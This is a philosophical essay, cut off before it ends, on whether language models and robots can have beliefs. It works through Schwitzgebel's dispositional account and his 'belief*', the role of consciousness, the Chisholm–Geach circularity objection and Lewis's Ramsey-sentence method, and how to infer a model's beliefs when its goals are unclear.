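We already adjust the human stereotype for animals. A dog that believes there is a bone under the tree will never say so, but we do not count its silence as evidence against the belief. Schwitzgebel thinks we are setting aside that part of the stereotype more than excusing the dog, and this misleads nobody because nobody expects dogs to talk. We might set aside bodily action for a chat model in the same way. An excuse would fit less well, because there is no obstacle we could remove that would let the model walk to the fridge.

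But setting aside the missing parts of the stereotype is riskier with a chat model than with a dog, because the model's fluent talk makes it easy to forget that they are missing. A dog's silence is a constant reminder that it is not a human believer.

Schwitzgebel suggests a list of purely textual dispositions for language models. A model should consistently assert P when asked about it, often bring up P where it is relevant, rarely deny P or claim ignorance of it, and draw straightforward conclusions from P together with other things it holds. These dispositions should last unless the model receives evidence against P. He calls the resulting state belief*, which leaves open whether the model is conscious.

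In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that the models then available did not generally meet these conditions, though they did well on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. When he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in the correct order and changed its answer to cobalt. Smolin and Wilder found the strongest models of 2026 so consistent that his judgment of models is probably more outdated than his list of conditions.

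The list needs an "all else being equal" clause, as the human stereotype does. Suppose a courier company tells its language agent not to reveal customers' addresses. The agent refuses to state an address, but it still sends the van there and groups the parcel with others for the same street. The refusal is as limited as Joe's silence, so it is excusable, unlike the muddled answer about manganese.

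The dispositions on this list may not go together in machines as they do in people. A pupil who can recite the elements in order from manganese to cobalt can normally say which one comes two places after manganese. In early 2025, one could not safely assume this of a model. If the dispositions don't go together in models, the human stereotype will lead us to make bad predictions about them, however sensible each item seems. A stereotype based on machines would predict better, but developers could then shape it to fit whatever their systems do. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the core of the human stereotype, including asserting P, reasoning from it, relying on it and giving it up in the face of good evidence, and to use experiments to determine what else belongs.

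Robots that share our surroundings need less adjustment. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing assistant robot that keeps a patient's pills in a certain drawer. Someone moves them while the robot is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the old drawer, says that they are supposed to be there and asks whether somebody moved them. It then searches or calls for help. A human nurse would behave the same way, apart from any feeling of surprise. Schwitzgebel expects that people will say the robot believed the pills were in the drawer, and will lose interest in whether it "really" did.

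By Schwitzgebel's pragmatic argument, whether people should say the robot "believes" something depends on what they want to know. The word is more useful to a ward manager who needs to predict where the robot will look than to a patient who wonders whether it is worried about the missing pills.

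## Whether a believer must be conscious

Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include dispositions to have experiences, such as feeling surprised when the beer is gone. A machine that says and does everything a believer would might therefore still fall short of believing if it isn't conscious, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be that machine. In 2025 Schwitzgebel wrote that scientists and the public mostly agreed that no AI system was yet meaningfully conscious. He expected this agreement to break down, perhaps soon, and thought that no test would restore it, because every test relies on assumptions about consciousness that some experts reject. If belief requires experience, we may be unable to settle whether machines believe until we settle whether they are conscious.

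### Creatures with only half of the stereotype

Schwitzgebel includes experience in his account of belief mainly because we care about it when we ask what people believe. Suppose your friend finds plaid dungarees hideous and your new boyfriend wears them. You want to know what she will say to him and what she will quietly think of him. In 2002 Schwitzgebel also noted that a missing experience is harder to excuse than missing behaviour. Joe, a miser, can easily believe there is beer in his fridge while telling a guest there is none. It is much harder to imagine that he fully believes there is beer but feels no surprise when he opens the fridge and notices there is none.

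Philosophers test how much experience matters to belief by imagining creatures that have only the behaviour or only the experience. A philosophical zombie has exactly the same body and behaviour as an ordinary person but no experiences. A zombie Joe would open the empty fridge, look disappointed and complain without feeling anything. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree about whether such a being has beliefs.

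Schwitzgebel expects more agreement when the person has experiences that don't fit the belief. In one case, a woman calls plaid dungarees hideous and refuses to wear them, but feels inner delight whenever she sees a pair. In another, she only has the experience of hearing a trumpet. Most people would hesitate to say that either woman believes they are hideous. This hesitation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a woman who felt delight would normally be disposed to admit it to somebody, so her behaviour would not really match a believer's. We have to imagine that she would never let it show, and Schwitzgebel concedes that such a pure case may be even harder to imagine coherently than a zombie. Even if we can imagine it, it suggests only that contrary feelings count against a belief, not that a believer must have feelings.

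Strawson's Weather Watchers are the reverse of zombies, since they think consciously about the weather but are rooted to the ground and cannot act on their thoughts. Strawson stipulates that they are not even disposed to behave, unlike paralysed people, whose dispositions we might call masked because a cure would let them show. If the Weather Watchers still believe that it is about to rain, belief does not require any behavioural disposition. Schwitzgebel excuses their lack of such dispositions because they are incapable of acting, but he is much less sure what people would say about someone who felt passionately confident that it would rain but, for no reason at all, had no inclination to say so or act on it.

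### What surveys about zombies found

Schwitzgebel cites Fischer and Sytsma's *Zombie Intuitions* to support his claim that people disagree about whether zombies have beliefs, but their survey asked about consciousness, not belief. Participants imagined scientists who scan a person and build an exact copy, molecule by molecule, that behaves just like the original, although "all is dark inside". Some read about a "zombie" and others about a "duplicate". They then rated several statements, including one that the copy would have feelings and emotions.

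Among the 188 participants who accepted that the copy had the same brain and behaviour as the original, 31% to 40% denied that the "zombie" was conscious, depending on the statement, but only 16% to 22% denied that the "duplicate" was. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word "zombie" brings film monsters to mind and distorts people's judgment. Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, is sceptical because philosophers made the same kind of argument for years with labels such as "imitation man", and the argument seemed no less effective with them. Philosophers find zombies easier to conceive of than the public does. In a survey of the profession, about 60% said zombies were conceivable and 16% said they were not.

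The results make it hard to learn much by asking ordinary people whether a zombie has beliefs. Most people seem to infer that anything with a human brain and human behaviour is conscious, so many who answered "yes" would be imagining a conscious being. We also can't assume that they would make the same inference about a language model, which talks like a person but has no human brain.

### Belief as a feeling of conviction

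Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, gives experience a much larger role than Schwitzgebel does. He holds that to believe P is to feel convinced that P, or to be disposed to feel convinced. This implies that the Weather Watchers have beliefs and that zombies don't.

The argument starts from David Lewis's claim that a madman might feel pain without its usual causes and effects. Lewis explained this by saying that the madman is in the physical state that has those causes and effects in other people. The explanation fails for a mad Martian who is the only one of his kind, because there are no normal Martians to compare him with. Yet we can imagine that he feels pain, and Smithies thinks we can likewise imagine that he feels convinced of something. If so, any theory that requires a belief to play a certain role in thought and action is too narrow, including Schwitzgebel's.

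The comparison with pain is questionable, because a pain could plausibly feel the same whatever it led to, but it is less clear that conviction could. Suppose the Martian feels convinced that a flood is coming, is not surprised when the land stays dry, and never draws any conclusion about floods. It is hard to say what makes this feeling a conviction and not just a pleasant feeling that accompanies a sentence. Smithies's argument from delusions is better. We call people with delusions irrational because of what they think, and in doing so we seem to assume that they believe it, even when they do not act on it.

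*The Mental Lives of Zombies*, an earlier paper by the same philosopher, applies a similar theory to a more ordinary case. An academic on a hiring committee sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but votes as if they were not. If she never judges foreign degrees to be inferior, the theory implies that she does not believe them inferior and that her conduct is at fault. Schwitzgebel would probably say that she is in between believing and not believing that the degrees are equally good, like Daniel, who says that all workers deserve equal respect but condescends to some of them. In *Phenomenal Dispositions*, Schiller objects to theories of this type on the grounds that a person can believe something without being disposed to judge that it is so. A possible example is Price's man who shows nearly every sign of believing that his brother dislikes him, but sincerely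 denies it.

If Smithies is right, a language model that isn't conscious has no beliefs, however well it reasons and acts. A conscious model might have beliefs, but its output could be a poor guide to them, because the theory allows convictions that lack their normal effects on behaviour.

### Leaving experience out

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a dispositional theory wide if it includes dispositions to have experiences, as Schwitzgebel's does, and narrow if it does not. A narrow theory can still include cognitive dispositions, such as being ready to draw conclusions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count Marcus and Robert Stalnaker as narrow dispositionalists. Stalnaker defined belief and desire by how they jointly guide action.

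Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case that language agents have beliefs on narrow theories depends on the design of the agents in the simulated village with the Valentine's Day party. Each agent has a file, called a memory stream, that records its observations in English. The agent uses a language model to score these memories for importance, pick out the relevant ones, draw general conclusions from them and plan its day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in this file stating P, because its presence disposes the agent to say P, infer from P and act on P. For a dispositionalist, though, the sentence matters only because of these effects, so a sentence the agent would never retrieve does not give it a belief.

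Narrow theories also make it easy for much simpler systems to have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory, a simple program that learns from rewards could count as a believer if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goal. Someone who finds this too generous could require a wider range of dispositions, for instance, without requiring consciousness.

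They argue for leaving experience out by imagining that an advanced alien species contacts us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. A wide dispositionalist can reply that we would know only that the aliens were at least in between believing and not believing. He might add that our confidence depends on a background assumption that such creatures are probably conscious, which the survey results make plausible.

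Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also complain that Schwitzgebel never argued that a wide theory explains more than a narrow one with cognitive dispositions. A narrow dispositionalist might say, for example, that the Weather Watchers believe it will rain because they draw conclusions about rain. But Stalnaker identified mental states by how they help to explain behaviour, and the Weather Watchers have no behaviour to explain. A narrow dispositionalist who follows him has to deny that they believe anything. Otherwise, the narrow dispositionalist must say what makes something a conclusion if it need not be conscious and could never affect what anyone does. This problem does not arise for language agents, because they act.

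*The Mental Lives of Zombies* reverses the complaint by asking why anyone would favour behaviour over experience. Early behaviourists did so partly because they hoped to avoid the problem of explaining consciousness. Most of their successors accept that the problem is real, so they need another reason to leave experience out of their accounts of belief.

If Schwitzgebel's method lets us set aside the part of the human stereotype that involves speech when we judge whether dogs have beliefs, perhaps it also lets us set aside the part that involves experience when we judge machines. Schwitzgebel would probably reply that we want to know about a believer's inner life. But he also says that we often care much more about behaviour than about inner life, and that he has no strong objection to a practical case for defining belief by behaviour alone. His disagreement with narrow dispositionalists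 is therefore milder than it first appears.

### Belief*

Belief*, the state that Schwitzgebel's list of textual dispositions describes, lets us talk about machines without first deciding whether they are conscious. It consists of behavioural dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that we can define in terms of behavioural ones. In full, his list for the belief* that P has five conditions:

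1. The model consistently outputs P when asked about it.
2. It frequently outputs P where P is relevant, for example to support an answer about Q.
3. It rarely claims ignorance of P, and rarely denies P or anything that obviously follows from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* clearly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
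5. These dispositions are relatively stable unless the model receives new evidence against P.

None of the listed conditions refers to experience, and the inner state in the fourth counts only because of the text it leads to. The conditions can still rule out a belief*. When Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 in early 2025 whether waffles were better than eggs, it sometimes preferred one, sometimes the other, and sometimes declined to choose, so it probably had no belief* on the matter. He says that how closely a model must meet the conditions depends on our purposes.

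Schwitzgebel calls a system a paradigm believer* if it clearly meets the conditions for belief* in many propositions. If the system is not conscious, he thinks it is at best in between believing and not believing, because it matches one important part of the stereotype for belief and lacks another. Daniel is in between on whether all workers deserve equal respect but fully believes that Paris is the capital of France, whereas an unconscious model would be in between even about Paris. Knowing that the model is in between therefore doesn't help us judge how firmly it holds a particular proposition, and for that we would need to know its beliefs*.

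### Dropping the asterisk

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will leave off the asterisk. They will want to say that one delivery robot knows a pavement is closed and another does not, or that a companion robot remembers its friend's birthday, and the ordinary words are the easiest to use. They may regard this as loose talk at first, but he expects it to seem literally true eventually.

Schwitzgebel describes this as a change in the meaning of "belief", so it would not show that unconscious robots believe things in his current sense of the word. After the change, people would use other words to ask whether robots are conscious. The word "sail" changed in a similar way when people began to say that steamships sailed. They had not discovered that steamships had sails, and they could still ask whether a ship had them.

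But the meaning will change only if "belief" now implies experience. If it doesn't, as narrow dispositionalists hold, the asterisk is unnecessary, and people who drop it will be using the word as they always have. Ordinary usage may not settle who is right, because until recently nearly everything that talked like a believer was also conscious, so speakers never had to decide whether the word required consciousness.

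Smithies tries to keep the debate from being merely about a word by first giving the concept of belief a role, which is to pick out the states that norms of rationality apply to, and then asking what could fill that role. Under these norms, beliefs should fit what we perceive, cohere with one another, and lead us to act in ways that would get us what we want if they were true. Suppose a language model generates the sentence "The train is running" and then, with no new information, generates a travel plan that treats the train as cancelled. Something has clearly gone wrong, but whether the model is irrational or merely faulty, like a stopped clock, seems no easier to decide than whether it had a belief in the first place.

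The change in usage could also affect what people think we owe to machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on one popular theory, a life goes better the more its owner's desires are satisfied. If language agents have desires, the theory seems to imply that things can go well or badly for them even if they are not conscious. People used to saying that a robot "wants" things might accept this conclusion without noticing that the word's meaning had changed. The philosopher Chris Heathwood holds that the desires that matter to wellbeing involve genuine attraction to something, not just a disposition to pursue it. Whether an unconscious agent can be attracted to anything in this sense depends on what attraction is, and dispositionalists could disagree about that as they do about belief.

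## The objection that the analysis is circular

A standard objection to dispositional theories of belief is that they rely on the notion they are supposed to explain. To define a belief by behaviour, a dispositionalist has to specify which behaviour goes with it, and apparently can't do this without mentioning desires and other beliefs. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a woman who believes that it will rain. She will probably take an umbrella, but only if she wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will keep the rain off.

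### The belief–desire circle

Two books made the objection well known, Roderick Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957) and Peter Geach's *Mental Acts*, from the same year. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. A behavioural analysis has to state what someone with a given belief is disposed to do, using only words for outward circumstances and behaviour.
2. What someone with a given belief is disposed to do depends on what she wants and what else she believes.
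3. So a correct statement of what she is disposed to do must mention desires and other beliefs.
4. We cannot get rid of the desires by analysing them as behaviour too, because what someone with a given desire is disposed to do depends on what she believes.
5. So no correct statement uses only words for outward circumstances and behaviour, and the analysis fails.

Several examples support the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. Geach criticizes Ryle's example of a gardener who shows that he expects rain by leaving the watering-can in the shed. In a passage that Place quotes, Geach points out that Ryle assumes, without saying so, that the gardener wants the plants to thrive. A disgruntled servant who hoped to ruin the garden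 would behave differently. Geach also mentions Samuel Johnson, who stood in the market-place at Uttoxeter as a penance. If Johnson first waited there bareheaded for a shower to start, he was acting on the belief that it would rain, but nobody could have known this without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

The fourth premise, that desire can't be defined without belief, makes the analysis circular. Suppose we define wanting to stay dry as being disposed to do whatever will keep one dry. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, rejects definitions of this type, citing Chisholm and Geach. A man who wants to stay dry may leave his umbrella at home because he thinks it won't rain. We could say instead that he is disposed to do whatever he *believes* will keep him dry, but this definition of desire relies on belief, which we had used desire to define.

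A dispositionalist might avoid this by treating awkward desires as masks. Gene would then be disposed to take an umbrella, but his love of rain would stop the disposition from showing, as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking. Schlosser (2020) rejects this reply in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* because he thinks the connection with desire is part of what belief is. Gene's case supports him. An unpacked glass breaks when struck, but if Gene merely stops loving the rain, he still has no reason to carry an umbrella until he wants to stay dry, so that desire is more like the blow than like the absence of packing.

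### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm gave his version of the argument while defending a thesis he took from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. James can believe that there are tigers in India whether or not there are any, but he cannot shoot a tiger unless there is one. Chisholm called sentences like the one about James's belief "intentional". He held that we never need them to describe merely physical things, but that we can't describe beliefs without either using them or inventing special psychological terms. We sometimes use them for machines, as when we say that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12, but we can easily replace that sentence with one about which keys someone presses and what appears on the slip.

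Chisholm looked for a similar replacement for people and started with expectation because he thought it was the easiest case. He considered saying that someone expects an event if she is in a bodily state that the event would "fulfil", or that its failure to occur would "disrupt". Disruption might be something like shock, which a physiologist could perhaps describe without mentioning the mind.

He then imagined that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. According to the definition, meeting her would fulfil Jones's bodily state, or not meeting her would disrupt it. This fails in several cases, and each condition we add to fix it uses another intentional term. Jones may meet his aunt but mistake her for someone else, so we have to add that he *takes* the woman to be his aunt. He may think the railway station is the bus terminal and be surprised to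 meet her there, so we have to add something about where he *believes* he is. If he stays only briefly and isn't concerned about her, he may feel nothing when she fails to appear. We could add that he is *looking for* her, but a stronger desire may still distract him.

Chisholm also considered defining belief by what people say. A. J. Ayer had suggested that believing in unicorns is partly a matter of being disposed to utter sentences with words that refer to unicorns. Chisholm replied that a word refers to something only because people use it to do so, and he doubted that anyone could explain this use without mentioning what those people believe. Rudolf Carnap had tried to, by proposing, roughly, that what a German speaker called Karl means by "Hund" is the condition an object has to meet for Karl to be willing to call it a Hund. But if Karl mistakes a fox for a dog, he will be willing to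 call the fox a Hund, so the proposal wrongly implies that the fox meets the condition. The obvious repair is to refer instead to the condition that Karl believes the object meets, but this explains the word's use by mentioning belief.

In a footnote to the same chapter, Chisholm responded to Braithwaite, who by 1946 held, roughly, that a person who believes a proposition acts in ways that will tend to satisfy his "springs of action" if the proposition is true. Chisholm pointed out that some people who wanted to survive a trip over Niagara Falls correctly believed that the water below was deep, yet acted in a way that did not tend to keep them alive. He added that Braithwaite would also have to define "spring of action" without using intentional terms.

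### Ohm's law and Stalnaker's pair

Place agrees that we cannot predict what people will do from their beliefs or their desires alone, but denies that this refutes Ryle. He compares the pair to voltage and resistance, which together determine the current through a conductor. By Ohm's law, the current equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so a 12-volt battery drives three amps through a four-ohm wire. Nobody can predict the current from the resistance alone, but this is no reason to deny that resistance is a dispositional property of the wire.

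This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a real disposition must produce its effects without help from other dispositions, but it doesn't answer Chisholm, who was asking for a definition. Physicists can define voltage as energy per unit of charge, without mentioning resistance, and then use voltage to define resistance. To use the comparison against Chisholm, a dispositionalist would need a similar way to define desire without mentioning belief, or belief without mentioning desire.

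Robert Stalnaker did not try to explain either one first. In *Inquiry* (1984) he defined them as a pair, roughly as follows:

- Someone desires P if she is disposed to do things that would tend to bring P about, supposing that her beliefs were true.
- Someone believes P if she is disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy her desires, supposing that P and her other beliefs were true.

The phrase "and her other beliefs" accounts for the Niagara case. A man who goes over the falls in a barrel may believe that the water is deep and that the barrel will hold together. If both beliefs were true, his plan might well work. It fails because he is wrong about the barrel, but that is no reason to doubt that he believes the water is deep.

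Stalnaker's pair describes well how belief and desire fit together, but each half still mentions the other. It also leaves too much open. A woman who takes an umbrella may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry. She may instead believe that umbrellas attract lightning and want to be struck. Both combinations fit the definitions, and if we are willing to credit her with odd enough desires, we can make almost any belief fit what she does. Stalnaker recognised this problem and added a further condition about where beliefs come from. When all goes well, a person is in the state of believing P because P is so. The woman's state is then about rain if rainclouds normally produce it. This helps a great deal, but it goes beyond what a believer is disposed to do, which was supposed to be enough. (It is also hard to apply to language models, whose goals are often unclear and who mostly learn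 about rain from text.)

### Defining all the terms at once

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to define several terms by their relations to one another without circularity. In his example, a detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names, and he describes each conspirator partly by what he or she did with the others, but they still understand him. The detective could tell the same story without the names, starting "There are three people such that the first...". If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did what the story describes, and no other three people did, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

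Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind, with words such as "belief" and "pain" in place of the unfamiliar names. The story consists of platitudes that everyone knows about what causes mental states, how they affect one another and what people in them tend to do. We can apply the method to a tiny theory with one belief and one desire:

> Seeing dark clouds tends to cause the belief that it will rain. Having a bad cold tends to cause the desire to stay dry. The belief and the desire together tend to cause a person to carry an umbrella when she goes out.

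We replace the belief with *x* and the desire with *y*, and put "there is some state *x* and some state *y* such that" at the front, which logicians write as ∃*x*∃*y*:

> ∃*x*∃*y* (seeing dark clouds tends to cause *x*, and having a bad cold tends to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to cause a person to carry an umbrella when she goes out)

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after Frank Ramsey, who introduced the technique. If we write R(*x*, *y*) for everything inside the brackets, the two definitions are:

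- S believes that it will rain if and only if ∃*x*∃*y* (R(*x*, *y*) and S is in *x*).
- S desires to stay dry if and only if ∃*x*∃*y* (R(*x*, *y*) and S is in *y*).

The words "belief" and "desire" no longer occur on the right-hand side, which mentions only clouds, colds, umbrellas and what tends to cause what. The definition of the belief still takes the desire into account, as Chisholm and Geach showed it must, but describes it only as a state that colds tend to cause and that helps cause umbrella-carrying. The argument's third premise is therefore true only in the sense that the analysis must mention states that *are* desires. The analysis doesn't have to use any word that means "desire", so the conclusion does not follow.

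Lewis's method removes mental words but not mental states. He insisted that if a theory is true, the things it describes exist. In *Naming the Colours*, he divides the introduction of a theoretical term into two parts, a claim that something plays a certain role and a stipulation that the term names that thing.

This example is much too small to define real beliefs. Dark clouds also make people gloomy, and if gloomy people with colds happened to carry umbrellas, gloom would fit the description of *x* as well as the belief does. Lewis thought that a theory's terms name nothing if two sets of things fit it equally well, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. He proposed including every platitude we can think of, which makes a second fit much less likely. He also allowed for mistakes in the theory. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37,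 we still know whom he means, as long as most of the story is right.

A strict dispositionalist faces an extra difficulty, because she defines belief only by its effects. She has to delete the clauses about clouds and colds, which leaves this:

> ∃*x*∃*y* (*x* and *y* together tend to cause a person to carry an umbrella when she goes out)

Here *x* and *y* have the same role, so the definitions of believing that it will rain and desiring to stay dry become equivalent. To tell them apart, she has to add more effects. *x* might combine with a wish to see the cricket to make a person check whether the match is still on, while *y* might combine with the belief that a sprinkler is running to make the person walk round the lawn. But each addition brings in another belief or desire, which needs its own variable and further effects to identify it. She can still use Lewis's method, but only on a large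 theory that covers many mental states together, so it won't give her a short definition of a single belief.

The dispositionalist must also be careful with the ordinary words that remain in her analysis. "Says that it will rain" contains a claim about meaning, and Chisholm argued that meaning depends on what speakers believe. She could refer to the sounds "It's going to rain" instead, but then the clause would apply only to English speakers. Even "carries an umbrella" may need a qualification about belief, because someone may pick up an umbrella believing that it is a walking stick. The theory can tolerate such cases because it states only what people tend to do.

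### Schlosser's inner bases

Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use Lewis's method as well as functionalists. Philosophers had generally assumed that they could not, because a Ramsey sentence is about inner states, which behaviourists refused to talk about. Schlosser proposes that the variables in the Ramsey sentence stand for the bases of dispositions to behave, in the way that a glass's molecular structure is the basis of its fragility.

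Schlosser gives the example of a man who tends to fall asleep when tired and to become jittery when he drinks too much coffee. We ascribe both dispositions to the whole man, but their bases lie in parts of him. These bases can interact, so after four cups of coffee he lies awake even though he is exhausted. In the same way, the bases of two of a woman's dispositions could combine to make her pick up her umbrella. Schlosser suggests that earlier writers missed this solution because they thought of a disposition as a bare fact about what the whole person would do in certain conditions, which left nothing inside the person to interact.

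Schlosser says that behaviourists can accept inner states that together cause behaviour and still be behaviourists, as long as they deny that these states represent anything. On his account, functionalists think that inner states carry contents such as "it will rain", while behaviourists ascribe contents only to the whole person.

This is a doubtful way to draw the distinction, because a functionalist doesn't have to believe in inner representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalism is also compatible with interpretationism. Schlosser's repaired behaviourist looks like a functionalist who does without inner representations. The label may not matter much, but not every dispositionalist can accept the repair. Braithwaite could, since he already took springs of action to be inner causes, but Ryle could not, because he denied that dispositions cause their manifestations.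 A superficialist has a different reason to hesitate, because the repair makes having a belief partly a matter of having inner states separate enough to combine with one another.

Schlosser himself rejects behaviourism, for two reasons unrelated to circularity. The first is that someone can intend to move to another town before she has any idea how to do it, and he thinks no particular behaviour goes with such an intention. This seems hasty, because even without a plan she is disposed to say that she means to leave and to refuse a five-year lease on her flat. The second is that people talk to themselves silently. A belief can show itself in inner speech, which isn't outward behaviour, so a behaviourist can't say what kind of event inner speech is. That is a serious problem for a theory that recognises only outward behaviour and dispositions to it, but liberal dispositionalists avoid it because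 they count private episodes among the ways a belief shows itself.

### Giving up the reduction

Chisholm's argument assumes that a dispositional theory is meant to turn talk about belief into talk about outward behaviour. Liberal dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel do not aim to do this. They are willing to say that someone who believes that it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella *if she wants to stay dry*, and to mention her other beliefs and feelings.

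Even if the analysis is circular, the theory has content, because it rules things out. It implies, for example, that a sentence stored in a person's head is not a belief if it makes no difference to what she would do, think or feel. Representationalists such as Fodor can agree with that, because they require the sentence to play the right role in thought. But the theory also implies that someone with the right dispositions has the belief even without such a sentence or any other representation, which representationalists deny. People can therefore have a real disagreement about what belief is without first agreeing on a definition that contains no mental words.

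Liberal dispositionalism is, however, less useful for defending physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Much of the interest in theories of belief from the 1960s to the 1980s came from philosophers who wanted to defend that view. If belief were only a set of dispositions to move and make sounds, it would pose no problem for them. A theory that explains belief partly by desires and feelings is compatible with physicalism but gives it little support, because the desires and feelings might turn out not to be physical.

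The theory also becomes harder to apply to an unfamiliar creature. With a person, we can use what we know about her desires to work out her beliefs. But if we don't yet know whether something has any mental states, a theory that refers to its desires and feelings gives us no independent place to start. Liberal dispositionalists could use Lewis's method to define all these states together, but to avoid mental words, they would have to describe experiences by their causes and effects, which Schwitzgebel does not promise to do.

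### Dispositions that people associate with believing

Schwitzgebel's theory also faces a charge of circularity that doesn't involve desire. He says that believing P is having the dispositions that people are apt to associate with *believing P*, so the word he wants to explain appears in his explanation.

He answers in a blog post, *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief* (2023), that this "might sound circular, but it's not", because he is basing an account of what belief is on common-sense psychology. His examples show how this works. The phrase "the dispositions people associate with believing that the ice is thin" refers to a list that includes skating warily, being surprised when someone skates safely across, assuming that a disc cut from the ice would break easily, and watching with curiosity as a fox walks over it. Once we have the list, we can say that having the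 belief consists in having enough of the dispositions on it, without using the original phrase. His comparison with extraversion works in the same way, since "the stereotype of an extravert" also stands for a list of tendencies.

For this answer to work, the stereotype must do no more than identify the relevant dispositions. Associating is something that minds do, and a person who associates wary skating with believing that the ice is thin presumably has beliefs about believers. If nobody could have a belief until people had formed a stereotype of it, the first believers would have needed beliefs about beliefs before they could have any beliefs. Schwitzgebel can avoid this by saying that people skated warily on thin ice, and believed that it was thin, long before anyone had a stereotype of such people. The stereotype specifies which of their many patterns of behaviour and feeling our word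 "belief" refers to. His remark in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* that scientists might construct the stereotype fits this reading well, since a pattern can exist before scientists describe it.

The theory still has two limits. First, there are infinitely many propositions a person might believe, so nobody can write out a list of dispositions for each. To produce the list for a new one, such as that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, we must already understand what believing it would involve. So the theory can explain what belief consists in, but someone who had no idea what the word "belief" meant could not learn it from the theory. Second, desires are still on the list. Schwitzgebel notes that someone who would like to see the other skaters fall in might not be disposed to warn them. He can therefore answer the charge about stereotypes, but he still needs the liberal reply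 to answer Chisholm and Geach.

### The circle in belief*

The circularity objection also applies to language models, although they seem an easier case because they resemble Chisholm's cash register. A model's weights fix the probability of every continuation of every prompt, so its dispositions to produce text could in principle be listed, without mental words, in an extremely long table of prompts and probabilities. But we could not tell from the table alone which entries make up the belief that the van leaves at six. To pick them out, we have to know which sentences mean that the van leaves at six and what else the model treats as true.

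The first requirement is less of a problem for models than it was for Ayer. If Chisholm is right, sentences get their meaning partly from what people believe, so it is circular to define human belief by dispositions to utter meaningful sentences. Belief* can be defined this way without circularity, because it is a state of models, and people gave the sentences their meaning before any model produced them. But this definition takes human belief for granted, so it cannot also explain human belief.

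The second requirement leads to a real circle. Schwitzgebel's conditions for the belief* that P include rarely denying what obviously follows from P and the model's other beliefs*, and commonly stating relevant things that they imply, so the definition of belief* mentions beliefs*. We can break this circle with a version of Lewis's method that looks for a set of propositions instead of inner states. The model's beliefs* are the members of the largest set of propositions that all meet Schwitzgebel's conditions once we replace "other beliefs*" in those conditions with "other members of the set". We require the largest set because an empty set meets the conditions trivially. If two sets tie for largest, the definition doesn't determine which of them contains the model's beliefs*, just as "the moon of Mars" doesn't determine which of Mars's two moons is meant.

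Schwitzgebel's conditions do not mention desires, but we have to appeal to desires once we allow for excuses. A courier company's agent that refuses to state a customer's address can still have a belief* about where the customer lives if it refuses in order to follow its instructions. Without that aim, the same refusal would count against the belief*.

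## Reading beliefs off a language model whose goals are unclear

Beliefs and desires produce behaviour together, so we can't infer a belief from an action without some idea of what the agent wants. This rarely causes trouble with people. If a stranger runs for a bus, we assume that she wants to catch it and conclude that she believes it is about to leave. We could be wrong, but she gets cold, tired and hungry as we do, and we have a lifetime's experience of what people want. A language model has no such bodily needs, and it is unclear what, if anything, it wants instead.

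### The sure route and the bridge

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant built on a language model for a route to an appointment that starts in 75 minutes. One route always takes 50 minutes. The other takes 30 minutes if a bridge is open and 90 if it is closed. The assistant picks the 50-minute route, and we want to know what it believes about the bridge.

Let *p* be the probability the assistant assigns to the bridge being closed. The bridge route then takes an average of 30(1 − *p*) + 90*p* = 30 + 60*p* minutes, which is more than 50 only if *p* is above 1/3. So if the assistant only wants to minimise the average journey time, it must think the chance that the bridge is closed is more than one in three.

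Now suppose the assistant treats being late as equivalent to a further 500 minutes of travel. The bridge route then counts as 590 minutes if the bridge is closed, and its average is 30 + 560*p* minutes. This is more than 50 whenever *p* is above 20/560, or about 0.036, so the assistant could be almost sure that the bridge is open and still choose the other route.

Even if we knew that the assistant was exactly indifferent between the two routes, we would have only one equation with two unknowns, *p* = 20/(60 + *c*), where *c* is the extra penalty for lateness. Changing the length of the sure route, as long as it still gets the user there on time, gives the same ratio again.

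### Four candidates for what a model wants

A model's goal may be to produce likely text, since developers first train it to predict the next word. If so, the assistant's choice shows what it believes a travel assistant would typically write at this point, and is only indirect evidence of what it believes about the bridge.

Another candidate for the model's goal is **reward in training**, since developers train the model further, often by having people rate its answers. If the raters disliked advice that risked making anyone late, this training would favour the sure route almost regardless of the odds. But a process that rewards something need not produce a desire for it. Evolution favoured ancestors who left descendants, for example, and one result is a taste for sugar, which we satisfy without thinking about descendants.

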